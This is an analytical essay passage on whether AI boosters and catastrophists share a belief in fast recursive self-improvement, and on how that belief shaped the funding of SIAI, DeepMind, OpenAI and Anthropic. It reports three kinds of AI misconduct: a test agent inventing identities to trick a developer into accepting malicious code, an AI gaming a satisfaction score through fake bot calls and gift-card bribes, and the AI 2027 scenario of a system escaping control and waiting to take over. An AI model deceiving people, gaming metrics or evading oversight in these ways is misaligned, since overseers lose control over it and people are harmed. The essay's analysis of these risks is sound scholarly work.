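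AI companies' leads have so far lasted only months, which supports LeCun's view. Guive Assadi, whose argument the host of AXRP summarised, goes further and suggests that many AIs with different aims would want to keep something like property rights, because an AI that helped to rob obsolete humans would have to worry that a better AI might one day rob it. Lifland doubts this because intelligence has limits, so there may eventually be no better AI to fear. He also thinks that in a fast takeoff a few governments or companies could settle the future at a single moment, however many AIs exist afterwards. But he said he had no strong view on how different a world with many AIs would be.

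A stronger reply is that several AIs can restrain one another without protecting people. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal and hand over to a joint successor. In the race ending neither is aligned, so two superintelligences are no safer for people than one. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that even if improvement spread freely among many AIs, it would not spread to human brains, and people would be left behind like a poor country that no one has reason to invest in. He conceded that in such a world having only some friendly AIs would still help, whereas with a single leader everything depends on one system.

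Rivalry between AIs therefore protects people if some powerful systems are on their side, which brings the argument back to the third premise. Rivalry is still a serious objection, because getting some systems right is easier than getting the first one right. In a separate objection, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the reading notes *Superintelligence 8*, criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. For example, an AI that is far better than people at physics may still have to wait for somebody to build a factory.

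### Where the two arguments part

The investment argument and the catastrophe argument follow the same course for longer than their conclusions suggest.

| | Investment argument | Catastrophe argument |
|---|---|---|
| Research | AI will soon do most AI research | The same |
| Speed | Capability will then rise fast | The same |
| Lead | The leading laboratory keeps its lead | The leading system gains an advantage that nobody can undo |
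| Control | The laboratory can direct what it has built (unstated) | The system may pursue other goals, and nobody corrects it in time |
| Result | Customers pay and shareholders receive the gains | People die or lose their say over the future |

Both arguments require a leader to pull away. For investors, one company has to stay ahead of other companies long enough to earn back the money, and a modest lead might be enough. The catastrophe argument requires an AI, or a group of AIs, to get ahead of humanity as a whole, though this would only have to happen once.

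The two arguments differ in the row on control. None of the five premises of the investment argument mentions it, but the premises about customers and shareholders assume it, because a laboratory can't sell the work of a system that won't do what it is told. Amadori and colleagues find the same split between the dominance doctrine, in which the first state or company to build superintelligence rules the rest, and the extinction doctrine. Both doctrines largely agree on the pace of progress and hold that an AI with the wrong goals could outmanoeuvre any human attempt to contain it, but they disagree about whether someone will solve the control problem in time. Amodei says he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly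 any argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Sales figures would not show which argument was right. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI is beyond human control by the end of 2027 but waits until 2030 to act, so that factories and power plants that can run without people can be built first. During 2028 and 2029 it does what its owners ask and the economy grows enormously, so investors in OpenBrain, the company that built it, would have done very well.

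## Whether the two camps really believe the same thing

The investment argument and the catastrophe argument share two premises, but that doesn't show that the people on each side believe them. Several critics think they do. These critics see boosters and catastrophists as members of one movement who disagree only about how AI will turn out.

This criticism combines three charges. The first is that both camps got their ideas from the same few people and forums. Proving it takes historical work on who taught, funded or recruited whom. The second is that both make the same prediction about AI, which is true only if they expect the same thing to happen at roughly the same speed. The third is that both benefit when the public believes the prediction. This is the hardest to prove, because a critic has to show that people would say something different if the belief didn't benefit them.

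### Where the ideas came from

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the fullest case for a common origin. In a 2024 paper they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping schools of thought: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to people using technology to become more than human. Rationalism is the community around Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong. Effective altruists use calculation to try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the far future.

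For *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres studied the writings of leading figures, histories of eugenics, and reporting on the money and connections between organisations, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025). They trace the bundle back through transhumanism to the eugenics of the early twentieth century and treat the AI utopia and the AI apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin". Torres names some of the personal links in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. For example, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", all belonged to the early Extropian movement. The investor Marc Andreessen put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, though next to "cyberpunk activist", so he may have been joking.

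The personal links are real, but they don't make the belief false. Francis Galton founded eugenics and also developed statistical correlation, which scientists rightly still use. Similarly, whether AI research will accelerate depends on things like the returns to research, not on the history of transhumanism.

A common origin weakens agreement as evidence. When forty people at a conference all expect AI to improve itself soon, their agreement is much weaker evidence if they all learned the idea on the same forum than if they reached it separately.

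In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with an ideology. Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share several assumptions: human minds are not special, the future will get very strange very quickly, AI is among the most important technologies for the future, and intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions that would astonish a medieval peasant, and that doesn't make them one party. People can also accept one part of the bundle without the rest. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but don't want to become posthuman.

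Brennan seems right about this. The assumption about strangeness comes closest to the belief in fast self-improvement, but someone could hold all four assumptions and still expect each round of AI research to be harder than the last. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres describes a singularity in which superintelligence leads either to immortality and abundance or to our destruction. The two camps therefore imagine similar endings, but they may still disagree about how fast superintelligence will arrive.

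### Who benefits from the belief

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's exaggerated claims at face value and turns them into warnings. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta would like investors to believe that it has an almost irresistible way to make people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating its sales pitch. A Vice podcast episode with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, applied the idea to AI.

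Vinsel's idea of criti-hype explains how a warning can help a company that the critic dislikes. But a warning is only criti-hype if the company's claim is exaggerated. If AI will soon do most AI research, someone who warns about it is correct. The idea can't settle whether AI will do this, so anyone who uses it against the catastrophists has to show separately that AI won't.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, tries to explain why AGI hype lasts. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints people, but "deep hype" relies on promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date, which nobody can check now, so money keeps coming in. Venture capitalists who say they are protecting humanity's future can also present an extreme gamble as a moral duty. O'Sullivan similarly complains that since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers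 have kept promising human-level AI in a couple of decades, which is soon enough to justify investment but too distant for anyone to hold them accountable.

Ten years ago, most claims about AGI were as hard to check as Belsunces Gonçalves says, but that is less true now. OpenAI has given March 2028 as the date for its automated researcher, and the *AI 2027* team has publicly graded its own predictions. Anyone will be able to see within a couple of years whether these forecasts were wrong. The promise that superintelligence will bring abundance for all is still hard to check.

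Another problem is that almost everyone in the debate accuses others of self-interest. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes Andreessen's accusation that some company heads warn about AI because regulation would protect them from start-ups. Socher, the head of Recursive, says that a pause would mainly help whoever is ahead. Both may be right about some people. But Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in the field, left Google over his fears about AI, and Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AI development entirely. Self-interest probably explains which beliefs attract money better than it explains why people hold them.

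### Optimists who expect less from AI

The claim that the two camps share a premise matters most for the thesis, and Fisher and Severini support part of it. They argue that the debate between hope and fear obscures a more basic disagreement about whether AI will transform society at all. "Transformationalists", both hopeful and fearful, think it will, while "skeptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. The two groups disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether past trends will continue.

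Fisher and Severini also distinguish strong transformationalists, who think the change is inevitable, from weak ones, who think it is likely. Kurzweil belongs to the first group and Bostrom to the second, because Bostrom makes his forecast conditional on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. The strong view needs much more evidence, and it encourages a race, since people who think a technology is inevitable will want to build it first. An awkward precedent for it comes from the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in the early 1900s that coal extraction kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

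Fisher and Severini treat the dispute as mostly philosophical. That was more convincing when they wrote in January 2025 than it is now, because measurements like METR's bear directly on whether AI is speeding up research. Those measurements are much weaker evidence about whether society will change as fast, so the paper is more convincing on that question.

Grouping hopeful and fearful people together also works only if the hopeful ones expect a transformation. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, thinks most of them don't. He calls them "normalizers" and says they argue about AI the way they argued about crypto or social media. Some are excited about start-ups and some think the press is too hostile to technology, but few believe that machines will soon far exceed people. He concludes that most AI optimists are really "superintelligence skeptics". If he is right, typical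 boosters are calm about extinction because they don't expect the superintelligence that might cause it.

Yglesias gives no numbers, but a study of Lex Fridman's podcast by Koçak and colleagues found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Ten speakers made one of the main optimistic arguments, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Six optimistic arguments relied instead on the idea that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave animals.

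The study also compared pairs of opposing arguments and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers agreed on everything else.

| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers make such claims |
|---|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 40% | 29% |
| What will happen | 26% | 11% |
| What is true now | 19% | 39% |
| What is good or bad | 11% | 17% |

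Forecasts account for more than twice their expected share of the disagreements. They should cause little disagreement if optimists and pessimists shared a forecast and differed only about the outcome, so this is evidence against the thesis, though not very strong. The "What will happen" category includes many forecasts unrelated to self-improvement, language models did the sorting, and the guests on one podcast are not a representative sample.

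### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the most developed version of the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI will spread through society at a speed that people and institutions largely set, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

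Their argument depends on separating four steps that people often lump together as AI progress. First, researchers invent better methods, such as a new model. Companies then turn the methods into products, and individuals start to use them. Finally, whole organisations change how they work to benefit fully. A laboratory can greatly speed up the first step while barely speeding up the last.

Electricity is their main historical example. Early factory owners replaced a big steam engine with a big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own small motor and reorganized the building, the work and staff training to match. This took about forty years, and better motors alone would not have sped it up much.

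Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will face the same delay, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked good to its developer, but missed about two thirds of cases when researchers tested it at a hospital. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly. Self-driving cars improved gradually because companies could collect experience on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. Much useful knowledge is also tacit, so a model can't learn it from text. Test scores don't measure these obstacles, because answering bar exam questions is different from a lawyer's daily work.

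They also point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The same argument applies to catastrophe. Intelligence is different from power, which an AI gets mostly from people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to hold back while a system is unreliable, because accidents cost money and bring in regulators. They also expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI. They regard misaligned superintelligence as too speculative to justify drastic policies, and prefer to help society withstand many kinds of harm.

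There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. A software update reaches millions of people overnight, whereas factories had to wait for electric motors and new buildings. New companies can also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older firms that adapt slowly. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, far faster than the early spread of electricity. But its revenue of $17.0 billion a quarter is still less than 0.1% of world output, so this growth shows that adoption can be fast from a low base, but not whether it will stay fast.

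The reply about catastrophe is stronger. A dangerous system in a laboratory doesn't need hospitals or building firms to adopt it. Axios describes an unusually permissive test in which one of Anthropic's agents invented identities and tried to trick a real developer into accepting malicious code. The agent caused no known harm and was nowhere near taking over anything. But nobody had decided to give it influence over that developer, so AI systems can sometimes seek power that no organisation has chosen to give them.

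Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that AI will soon transform society, and they doubt that there will be a sudden jump to superintelligence. A catastrophist could accept nearly all of their argument about adoption and still worry about what happens inside a laboratory before anyone outside adopts the technology.

### Seven people in their own words

The table gives a rough placing of seven well-known people, based mainly on what they have said in public.

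| | AI will soon do most AI research | Progress will then be very fast | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Dario Amodei | Yes | Yes | Good if developers are careful, but with a serious risk of disaster |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Plausible, but not essential to his case | Yes | Extinction, unless people stop |
| Richard Socher | Yes | More gradual | Good |
| Marc Andreessen | Not part of his main argument | Fast economic growth, with people in charge | Good |
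| Yann LeCun | Not with present methods | No | Good |
| Timnit Gebru | No | No | Harm from systems that already exist |

Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Amodei clearly share the premise with Yudkowsky. Altman said on a podcast in 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that he had been waiting for it all his life. Amodei prefers the phrase "the AI exponential", according to Axios, and his company says Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Yudkowsky has relied less on speed in his recent work, but he still expects a superintelligence to be far more capable than people.

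Altman and Amodei are less consistent about AI's effects outside the laboratory. Amadori and colleagues think that both men's essays fit the replacement doctrine, in which AI takes over most jobs but countries, companies and the economy carry on in recognisable form. This is odd, given how fast both expect AI to improve. Altman has also said on Fridman's podcast that AI will destroy some jobs, create others and leave society richer, a description that could also fit the tractor. Someone can expect AI to improve very fast and the economy to adjust fairly calmly, but that combination needs an argument. Yudkowsky avoids this problem because he expects AI's effects to be as extreme as its progress.

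Socher is the strangest case, because his company exists to build AI that improves itself, yet he told Fortune's audience that self-improvement "is on a spectrum" and isn't a switch that suddenly makes everything go crazy. He answers the story about factories full of robots that build more robots by asking whether people have heard of the supply chain (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*). This normal-technology argument is reasonable, but if supply chains slow down a robot army, they also slow down the new materials and medicines that his investors hope for.

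He also describes telling an AI to raise a customer satisfaction score. The quickest way was to build a million bots that would call the hotline and give top marks. When the ratings had to come from real customers, the AI offered $1,000 gift certificates. Socher answers that a company would turn off an AI that behaved like this, because the company would be losing money. Lichtenberg points out that this assumes the company can turn it off. A catastrophist could use the same story as an example of the problem.

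Andreessen, one of the most enthusiastic boosters, expects AI to bring enormous benefits, including cures for all diseases and interstellar travel, and calls building it "a moral obligation". But in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he also writes that AI has no goals of its own and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. His optimism depends on people using a very good tool, and it would hold even if AI never designed its own successor. His main argument therefore doesn't use the belief the two camps supposedly share.

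LeCun doesn't share it either. He thinks present methods won't lead to human-level AI and expects superintelligence to emerge gradually. He and Andreessen fit Yglesias's description quite well.

Gebru belongs in neither camp. In an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, she and Torres call AGI an "imagined system" and argue that engineers can't test it for safety because nobody has defined what it is for. They would rather developers built systems with a clear purpose. They also say that talk of future extinction helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm they are causing now. One can accept these arguments and still think that automated research is coming, since a badly defined system can be very capable.

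### What researchers say when asked

Famous people are a poor guide to a whole field, so it helps to look at less prominent researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier laboratories, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

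But in sixteen of the interviews, researchers also doubted that growth would be explosive, citing technical limits such as scarce compute. Fifteen people distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Participant 6, a frontier laboratory researcher, thought the discussion was too "all or nothing" and expected gradual change. So 23 of the 25 researchers didn't dismiss self-improvement, but many of them doubted that it would lead to explosive growth.

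The researchers at the laboratories mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw large obstacles. One former laboratory researcher attributed this to experience, since people inside had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Sceptics pointed out that the laboratories have investors to impress. Both explanations could be true, and people who already believe research can be automated are also more likely to apply for jobs at the laboratories. In academia the pressure goes the other way, and one PhD student said that people who raise an intelligence explosion risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

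The sample probably exaggerates agreement that the loop is possible. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improvement. People who think the subject is silly are less likely to write such papers or spend an hour talking about it.

An earlier survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), found much more doubt. It defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. About 42% of the experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Safety researchers were more confident in existing methods than the other groups, with an average agreement of 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.3 for people in industry and 2.4 for academics.

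That is what we would expect if Yglesias is right. Field also found that experts tended towards one of two views. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought the risks were overstated and wanted AGI sooner. People who saw it as an agent that might escape control expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation. The first group sounds like boosters, but they were optimistic because they thought of AI as ordinary software. Only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, and few of them were safety researchers, so the exact averages don't mean much. Opinions have probably changed since.

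Amadori and colleagues reach a compatible result by reading what experts have written. People who hold the dominance and extinction doctrines commonly expect automated research to bring fast progress, but most who hold the replacement doctrine expect slower progress. Many ordinary boosters belong to that last group, so the thesis needs to be narrowed. The heads of some leading laboratories, their most committed investors and the best-known catastrophists share a belief in fast self-improvement, but many people who simply like AI and want more of it do not.

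### Interest rates as a test

What people say about AI is cheap, but saving and borrowing involve their own money. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this idea to test whether financial markets expect AI to transform the world. They started from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the return on a safe loan after inflation:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly extinction risk + θ × growth

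Impatience is how strongly people prefer to have things now rather than later. θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who has become twice as rich.

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to save today, and someone who expects to be dead by then has none. Both will want to spend now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest before they will lend. Boosters and catastrophists should therefore both predict higher interest rates, though for opposite reasons.

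Suppose impatience is 1% a year and θ is 1.

| Expectation | Growth | Yearly extinction risk | Real interest rate | Price today of $100 in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary future | 2% | 0% | 3% | $74 |
| Explosive growth | 10% | 0% | 11% | $35 |
| Likely doom | 2% | 5% | 8% | $46 |

A yearly risk of 5% compounds to about 40% over ten years. If most investors held either belief, the price of long-term bonds would crash.

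Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in 2023 and concluded from low long-term rates that markets did not expect either outcome in the next few decades. They supported the formula with data from many countries, in which long-term real rates tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. From 2023 to 2025 the real yield on ten-year American government bonds stayed between about 1% and 2.5%, which resembles the first row of the table much more than the other two.

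*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If investors had treated each release as a step towards explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. On average they fell, mostly on long-term bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's economic model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought that extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. Neither camp would have predicted this. Still, the study covers a limited number of releases, and other news also moves bond yields. It also can't show how investors reacted to the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, which came after these releases.

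Low interest rates are compatible with many investors taking both camps somewhat seriously, but not with most of them agreeing with either. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and otherwise expect an ordinary future. The bond in the example is then worth 10% less, or $67, and the interest rate rises only from 3% to about 4.1%. A 10% chance of almost unlimited wealth has at most the same effect. Central banks and government borrowing can move rates by that much, so an observer might never notice the effect. But if investors put the chance of extinction at 50%, the rate would be above 10%.

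The test also doesn't directly measure AI research. If the loop ran very fast inside a few laboratories while the economy took decades to adapt, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, interest rates could stay low for years. And investors can be wrong. Someone sure that they are could borrow at today's long-term rates and spend the money, or bet on bond prices falling, although a catastrophist would profit from that bet only if prices fell before the catastrophe.

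AI shares rose a great deal while real interest rates stayed ordinary. An investor who expects Anthropic to sell a lot of software can buy its shares without expecting the economy to grow 10% a year or the world to end, and bond prices suggest that most shareholders in AI companies expected neither.

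## How the belief helped found and fund the laboratories

Low interest rates suggest that most investors don't expect AI to transform the world soon. But some of the laboratories' founders and first funders did expect this, years before the laboratories had anything to sell. What they wrote at the time is the best evidence of how much this belief mattered, because founders looking back have good reason to describe a business decision as a mission.

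### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supplied early money. They wanted superintelligence to arrive sooner. Yudkowsky planned to write a "seed AI", a program just capable enough to take over the work of improving its own code. He assumed that a mind far more intelligent than people would also work out what is right.

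Within a few years he had come to think that intelligence doesn't bring good values with it, and that his project could have killed everyone if it had worked. But he still expected self-improvement to be fast. This expectation had been his reason to hurry, and it later became his reason to solve alignment before anyone built a self-improving machine. The belief was clearly decisive for the Institute, which had no product or customers and would have had no purpose without it.

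The Singularity Summits, conferences that began at Stanford in 2006, brought together people who were hopeful about AI and people who feared it. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both spoke at the first one. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, helped pay for the conferences and gave the Institute more than $1 million over the years. That was a lot for such a small field. Even in August 2015, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* put the Institute's annual budget at about $1 million. By then the Institute had sold the summits and changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

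### DeepMind and its first investors

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the 2010 summit in San Francisco. Hassabis was a neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and games designer, and Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. They were starting DeepMind, a London company, with Mustafa Suleyman. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, whose venture firm reportedly invested about $2.25 million.

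Legg took rapid self-improvement seriously but didn't rely on it. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he guessed that a team of people, rather than the machine itself, would take AI from human level to well beyond it, and that the machine might improve itself after that. He thought this self-improvement could be very fast, or could be impossible because extra computing power might add less and less intelligence. He also named AI as the greatest risk of the century. DeepMind's research plan, which drew on neuroscience and reinforcement learning, would have made sense even to someone who expected no intelligence explosion.

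The belief helped DeepMind raise its first money, when few ordinary investors would listen to a plan for AGI. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, had read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and become alarmed. He invested in DeepMind and joined its board, partly to encourage work on safety. Elon Musk also invested, and later said he had wanted to keep an eye on AI rather than earn a return. Both men feared the company's success but invested because they thought someone would succeed anyway and they wanted to be close by.

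Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The founders insisted on an ethics board as part of the deal, but Musk was not reassured.

### OpenAI in 2015

In early 2015 Sam Altman ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator and had no AI company of his own. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "a powerful force" and that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", though he said it might also be gradual.

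In the second part, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts*, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. He proposed, among other things, that self-improving software should need a person's intervention before each new round. He also thought a great deal would depend on the first superhuman system. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" Amodei, who later founded Anthropic. The others included Holden Karnofsky, who later arranged a large grant to OpenAI, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time.

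A few months later Altman had a different plan. In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. He didn't mention self-improvement in the email, but his blog posts explain why he thought it mattered so much who was first.

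Musk had his own reasons to fear Google. He had given $10 million for research on AI risk that year and publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, reportedly regarded superintelligent AI as the next step in evolution and dismissed efforts to protect humanity from it as "speciesist". In February 2016 Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

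The public case for OpenAI was different. In an exchange that the Future of Life Institute reprinted, the journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's two chairmen what would happen if a bad person got hold of the technology. Altman answered that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad one, just as most people contain the few who are dangerous. This assumes that no single AI can get far ahead of the rest, in which case it matters much less whether Google is first.

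The blogger Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, attacked the plan within days. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he imagined inventors who respond to the threat of a nuclear monopoly by sending every household instructions for a bomb that usually explodes on the workbench. Someone forwarded the essay to Musk, and OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, replied to the group within the hour. He accepted that in a "hard takeoff", a very sudden advance in AI, openness would make it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI. He proposed that OpenAI share less as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

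This is the most direct evidence that OpenAI's founders considered rapid self-improvement at the time. It shows that they took the possibility seriously enough to plan for secrecy, but not that they were sure of it. In 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky had wanted to prevent a race, so he probably didn't take this as a compliment.

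### Paying for OpenAI

OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments, a figure Musk had suggested so that the project wouldn't sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. The nonprofit raised much less. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors (Fortune, 2024). Musk testified in 2026 that his share was $38 million (Legum, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*, 2026).

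One of the larger donors was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the effective altruism movement, which in March 2017 recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. It had already said there was at least a 10% chance that AI would bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within twenty years, a prediction that doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, which included a board seat for Karnofsky, rather than from the work the money would pay for.

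The grant was controversial. A blog post from that April, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that OpenAI's real gain was approval from people worried about safety. Six months later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* recorded a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million, an eighth as much, also over three years. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties could have biased the decision to fund OpenAI, but could also have given Karnofsky unusually good information. The grant can't have caused OpenAI's founding, because OpenAI had already existed for more than a year.

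By then the founders' main problem was the price of computers. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. A month later he wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. He thought that in as little as four years, given the right algorithm, there would be a real chance of running an experiment overnight and "waking up to AGI". He based this very short timeline on faster hardware and didn't suggest that AI would do the research.

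Fear of a decisive lead still affected the founders' negotiations in 2017 over turning OpenAI into a company. Musk wanted control at the start. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, objected that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship and that Musk feared Hassabis would create one, so it made no sense to let Musk become a dictator instead.

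Musk refused to keep funding OpenAI unless the others committed to remaining a nonprofit, and he left the board in February 2018. That December he estimated that without billions of dollars a year, OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant beside Google. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. The reason given in the draft announcement was that a nonprofit couldn't raise enough money for computing and staff. Anyone who wanted to train very large models would have faced the same costs, whatever they thought about self-improvement.

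### Anthropic in 2021

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and early in 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister and five other former colleagues. Musk says they left because they lost trust in Altman's leadership, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk is not a neutral source, but Anthropic's founders have also described disagreements over safety and OpenAI's direction.

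Amodei had known the self-improvement argument since at least 2015, when he read Altman's drafts. But Anthropic's first funding announcement, in May 2021, was about making large models more reliable and easier to interpret, and contained no forecast of an intelligence explosion. The founders were more confident about scale. Several had shown at OpenAI that language models improve predictably with more data and compute. Someone who trusts that trend can expect powerful AI soon even if people still do all the research.

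Anthropic's early investors are better evidence that the belief helped fund the laboratories. Tallinn led the first round, which raised $124 million and included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had made effective altruism part of his public image, led a $580 million round in April 2022, with about $500 million coming from his companies. FTX collapsed that November, and its administrators later sold the stake for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

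The danger of superintelligence was plainly decisive for Tallinn, since he had spent a decade paying for work on it. Bankman-Fried's motive is harder to judge, because he gave to causes connected with AI risk but also bought stakes in hundreds of companies. He could have wanted these shares to make money from AI or to help make it safe.

By 2023 Anthropic was using the prospect of a decisive lead to attract investors. In a pitch that TechCrunch obtained, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. So far the prediction looks wrong, because the leading companies are still only months apart.

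### Why careful people should build it first

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic shared a line of reasoning that needed ideas from both camps. They reasoned that someone would build superintelligence whatever they did, and that whoever built it first might gain a lead nobody could close. Since they believed they would be more careful than the others, they concluded that they should try to be first. A catastrophist can reach this conclusion out of fear and then act just as a booster would.

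Fisher and Severini find part of this reasoning in Vinge's 1993 paper. Vinge expected accelerating technology and an intelligence explosion. He also expected competition to drive people towards superintelligence, because they would do anything to have it first. He meant this as a prediction about human nature, but twenty years later it had become a reason to start a company.

The belief in fast self-improvement matters most to the part of the argument about being first. If AI improves slowly, a six-month lead matters little, and a careful group could do as much good by writing safety standards or checking other people's models. But if fast self-improvement could make that lead permanent, declining to build AI looks irresponsible.

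Even then, the conclusion follows only if joining the race doesn't make it much more dangerous. Suppose a careless laboratory working alone would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 20%, and a careful one with a probability of 10%. If the careful laboratory joins and has a one in three chance of winning, the average risk falls to about 16.7%. But if competition makes both laboratories hurry, and this adds more than about 3.3 percentage points to the risk at each, everyone would have been safer if the careful laboratory had stayed out. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small increase in risk from haste can cancel the benefit of joining.

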